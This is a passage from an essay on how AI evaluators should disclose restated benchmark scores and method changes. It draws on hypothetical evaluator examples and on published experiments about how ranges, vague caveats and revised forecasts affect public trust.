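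The honest notice uses three of the four policies. Larkfield restates Plover 1's score to correct an error and leaves a gap for Tern 1. It also runs the old tasks one last time on Tern 3. That run is the most valuable part of the notice, because it shows that the new tasks raise the newest model's score by about as much as they raise the other models' scores. Larkfield could have estimated a link for Tern 1 from the four overlap models, but all of them are much stronger than Tern 1.

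### Experiments on readers

Evaluators may worry that people will trust them less if they publish such notices. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on uncertainty, from four online experiments with 4,249 people in all and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. The second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third instead read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers for more trust:

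| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in its source, whereas the vague caveat lowered both. With all four experiments pooled, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague caveat reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the source hardly changed with a range but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with a vague caveat. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but people didn't notice that the number was uncertain.

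In the BBC experiment, some readers of a real article on unemployment read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They rated the figure as less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They used the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care for COVID-19, given as 17%. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, ranges did not significantly reduce trust even when the figure was a forecast. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

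In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) observe that forecasters can be reluctant to change a forecast when better information arrives, because they think users value consistency. But they found that inconsistency reduced trust much less than inaccuracy did. Their 2018 poster on this research, *The Impact of Inconsistent Forecasts on Trust*, describes a first experiment in which 363 people saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, for example 2 inches and then 4. Participants decided whether to close the schools, with 6 inches as the critical amount, then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecast. The inconsistent forecasts differed by 1.5 inches on average, and half of them crossed the critical amount.

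None of these experiments was about AI, and they leave out much of what matters for AI estimates. Each reader in the uncertainty experiments saw a single text on one occasion, and nobody asked them whether a difference between two editions came from a change in the world or in the method. The width of the range is probably a less serious gap. The third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues included a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, which is as wide in proportion as METR's interval for Opus 4.6, and that range did not significantly lower trust in the number.

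Participants in the snow experiment saw forecasts change, but they also soon saw the outcome and could judge the forecaster by it. A forecast about automated research may take years to resolve, so readers have little besides its revisions to judge it by. An AI company also gains or loses from its own risk estimates, whereas weather forecasters have no stake in how much snow falls. Finally, readers' trust doesn't show that they understand an estimate, because an evaluator could keep that trust with a misleading chart as long as nobody looked closely.

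### Does disclosure bury the message or invite distrust?

The parts of a notice like Larkfield's that a reader needs are short. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences, and the BBC gave its range in four words in brackets. A press officer might still object that nobody will read such a notice and that the public needs one clear number. That objection has some force for long reports, which do bury their findings and let a company hide a change of method on page 140 and claim to have disclosed it.

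If the cause of a change won't fit into the headline, the evaluator can leave out the comparison. "Tern 3 completes 68% of our new tasks" is shorter than either of the headlines above and isn't misleading. An evaluator has to explain the change of method only if it announces a change in the score.

The other objection is that frequent restatement makes an evaluator look unreliable, and the payroll dispute shows that this is a real risk. The experiments are somewhat reassuring. Besides the snow results, Kerr and colleagues cite a study of British GDP figures in which warning readers that the estimate was likely to change had no effect on their trust in the source. But those readers saw only the warning, not five changes to the figure.

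Restating older scores less often makes the changes easier for readers to follow. Suppose an evaluator adjusts its link every month, and each adjustment moves all the older scores up or down by one point at random. After a year, readers have seen twelve revisions, and the scores have typically moved by a net 3.5 points or so. A single revision at the end of the year would produce the same net change and need only one explanation. Statistical offices make their larger adjustments on a schedule like this, which also answers the suspicion that they revise when it suits them.

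Publishers should not wait for the annual revision to correct an error or report a change that moves a model across a safety threshold, because a company may weaken its protections in the meantime based on the old figure.
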